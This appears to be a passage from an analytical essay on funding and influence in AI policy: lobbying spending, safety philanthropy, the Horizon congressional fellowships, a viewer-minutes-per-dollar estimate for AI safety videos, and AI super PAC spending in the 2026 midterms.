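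Companies and investors that oppose regulation can spend much more. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as the year before. A news article reposted by Espiritdescali reports that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying that year, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $80,000. The companies' totals include lobbying on every other subject, from taxes to privacy, so these figures overstate the gap on AI.

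Some of the money is impossible to trace. American non-profits rarely have to name their donors in public. Nathan Leamer, who complained in the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", runs Build American AI, the non-profit arm of an industry campaign network. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Build American AI can buy advertisements about political issues without disclosing who paid. The sponsor of Engagious's dial tests is also unknown.

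### Does publicity bring in money?

Elon Musk is the best early case of publicity leading to funding. He recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in January 2015. Because the same person praised the book and then funded the work it called for, this is better evidence than a general rise in donations would be. But Musk was also an adviser to the institute, so its staff may have persuaded him in private. Some of the money that fear of AI raised also helped to build an AI company. Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, describing the grant as support for safety work.

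Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million to AI safety and other causes by the end of June. FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt that November, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI safety lost one of its richest donors just as public interest in AI took off. The collapse had nothing to do with publicity about AI, so comparing donations with news coverage that winter would have been misleading.

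The timing of grants around the 2023 letters is also weak evidence that publicity affects funding. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, about six months before the statement on extinction. It gave RAND, a large think tank, $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter and probably too soon for the letter to have prompted it. In August, soon after the letters, Ford made its second grant to DAIR, a critic of the warnings. Coefficient's series starts in 2024, too late to show whether its giving jumped in 2023.

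In 2026 the largest increase in funding came before the largest wave of publicity. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and Jacob Coxon didn't resign until 8 September. Coefficient attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI, the AI companies' growing revenue and the prospect of new donors. Headlines might also influence a funder without its noticing, but those in September came too late to explain the August grants.

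Any effect of that September on funding may appear sooner than it would have in 2023, because Coefficient now decides much faster. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after their first conversation.

### The policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. A 1970 law allows such arrangements. Fortune (2023) described the story as a reminder of how open the government is to special interests.

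Three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. His office wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's licensing plan. Blumenthal may therefore have heard these arguments from the fellow as well as from the scientists who testified to his subcommittee.

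Politico also described work at RAND, where the researcher Jeff Alstott shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients of one email to keep the proposal off the public internet, which RAND said was because it wasn't finished. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about existential risk. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

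Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on the company's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy.

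Open Philanthropy answered that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that applicants need not share any worldview. Horizon's later web page did not include that wording.

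The reporting is good evidence that one donor paid for access to the offices writing AI policy. It is much weaker evidence that the fellows changed what those offices did, and the headline's claim that they "took over Washington" goes well beyond what was reported.

Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported a similar arrangement on the industry's side in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting six AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. Both arrangements provided technical expertise to Congress, which has few technical experts of its own.

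The articles did not stop Horizon's funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2023. For 2024, the main entries are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, which pass on gifts from other people. The original donors are now harder to identify, although a former chairman of the congressional ethics office had told Politico that there should be full disclosure. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated much of the criticism. Horizon was still recruiting in July 2026, and its recruitment notice listed past placements at the White House, the Department of War and Senate committees.

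### What a minute of attention costs

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how much viewing time AI safety videos bring in for each dollar. They multiplied the minutes people watched by three weights:

adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures how influential the audience is, with an average person set at 1. Qf covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. Qm measures how much the donor agrees with the message. Dividing the result by the cost gives adjusted minutes per dollar.

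Take Robert Miles, whom people in the field named most often when Abramovitch asked about AI safety YouTubers. The study put his viewing time at 31.6 million minutes and his costs at $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. It gave his audience a weight of 12 and used his videos as the standard for Qf, which makes that weight 1. A donor who fully agreed with his message would also set Qm at 1, so the adjusted figure would be

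31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 minutes per dollar

Miles then replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He also estimated his viewing time at 143.7 million minutes, mostly from his appearances on another channel, Computerphile. Those figures raise his unadjusted score to about 479 minutes per dollar, 15 times the original. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Using the $1 million with the longer viewing time gives 144 minutes per dollar. The score depends heavily on what counts as a cost and which videos count as his.

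The weights are even less certain. Abramovitch based Miles's high audience score partly on asking about 50 people, most of whom he met at Mox, a San Francisco workspace, and at a local social event. Another creator, Michael Trazzi, objected that the study had underestimated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten. He also gave his own work much higher weights than the study did.

More generally, the study usefully shows that good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while a Super Bowl advertisement delivered about eight unadjusted minutes, excluding production costs. But the formula doesn't measure whether viewers learned anything, changed their minds or did anything afterwards. It also counts a hundred minutes watched by one fan the same as one minute watched by each of a hundred newcomers. And it gives an average for past spending, but a donor needs to know what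 the next dollar would achieve.

Funders are nevertheless using estimates of viewing time per dollar. Mox announced a paid fellowship for 20 video creators and justified it with an estimate of 120 viewer minutes per dollar, calling this "attention arbitrage".

### Campaign money in 2026

The most public spending came in the American midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its main opponent was Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name), which wants stricter rules. Half of the $80 million it had raised came from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives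 these results:

| Group | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The percentages make Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays WIRED's finding that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* attributes the $4.8m to two committees, one of which belongs to Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the other as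 closely linked to the group.

Leading the Future's best-known victory was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. One advertisement attacked his earlier job at Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use. Voters persuaded by that advertisement were reacting to immigration policy, so his defeat is poor evidence that they opposed AI regulation.

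The Bores race is also the clearest sign that publicity affects funding, in this case by putting donors off. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees protested heavily. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. By then, both groups had largely withdrawn from open contests. An analysis by The Intercept, published five days before the election and cited by HR NEWS, found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

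Winning candidates didn't always hold the views their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the group also supported Jay Obernolte, whose leadership on AI it praised. Obernolte co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act.

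Public First can claim two notable winners in Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. But because of the filibuster, a group needs fewer allies in the Senate to stop a bill than to pass one. Leading the Future benefits only partly from this, because it wants a national law that overrides the states' rules, which would also need 60 votes.
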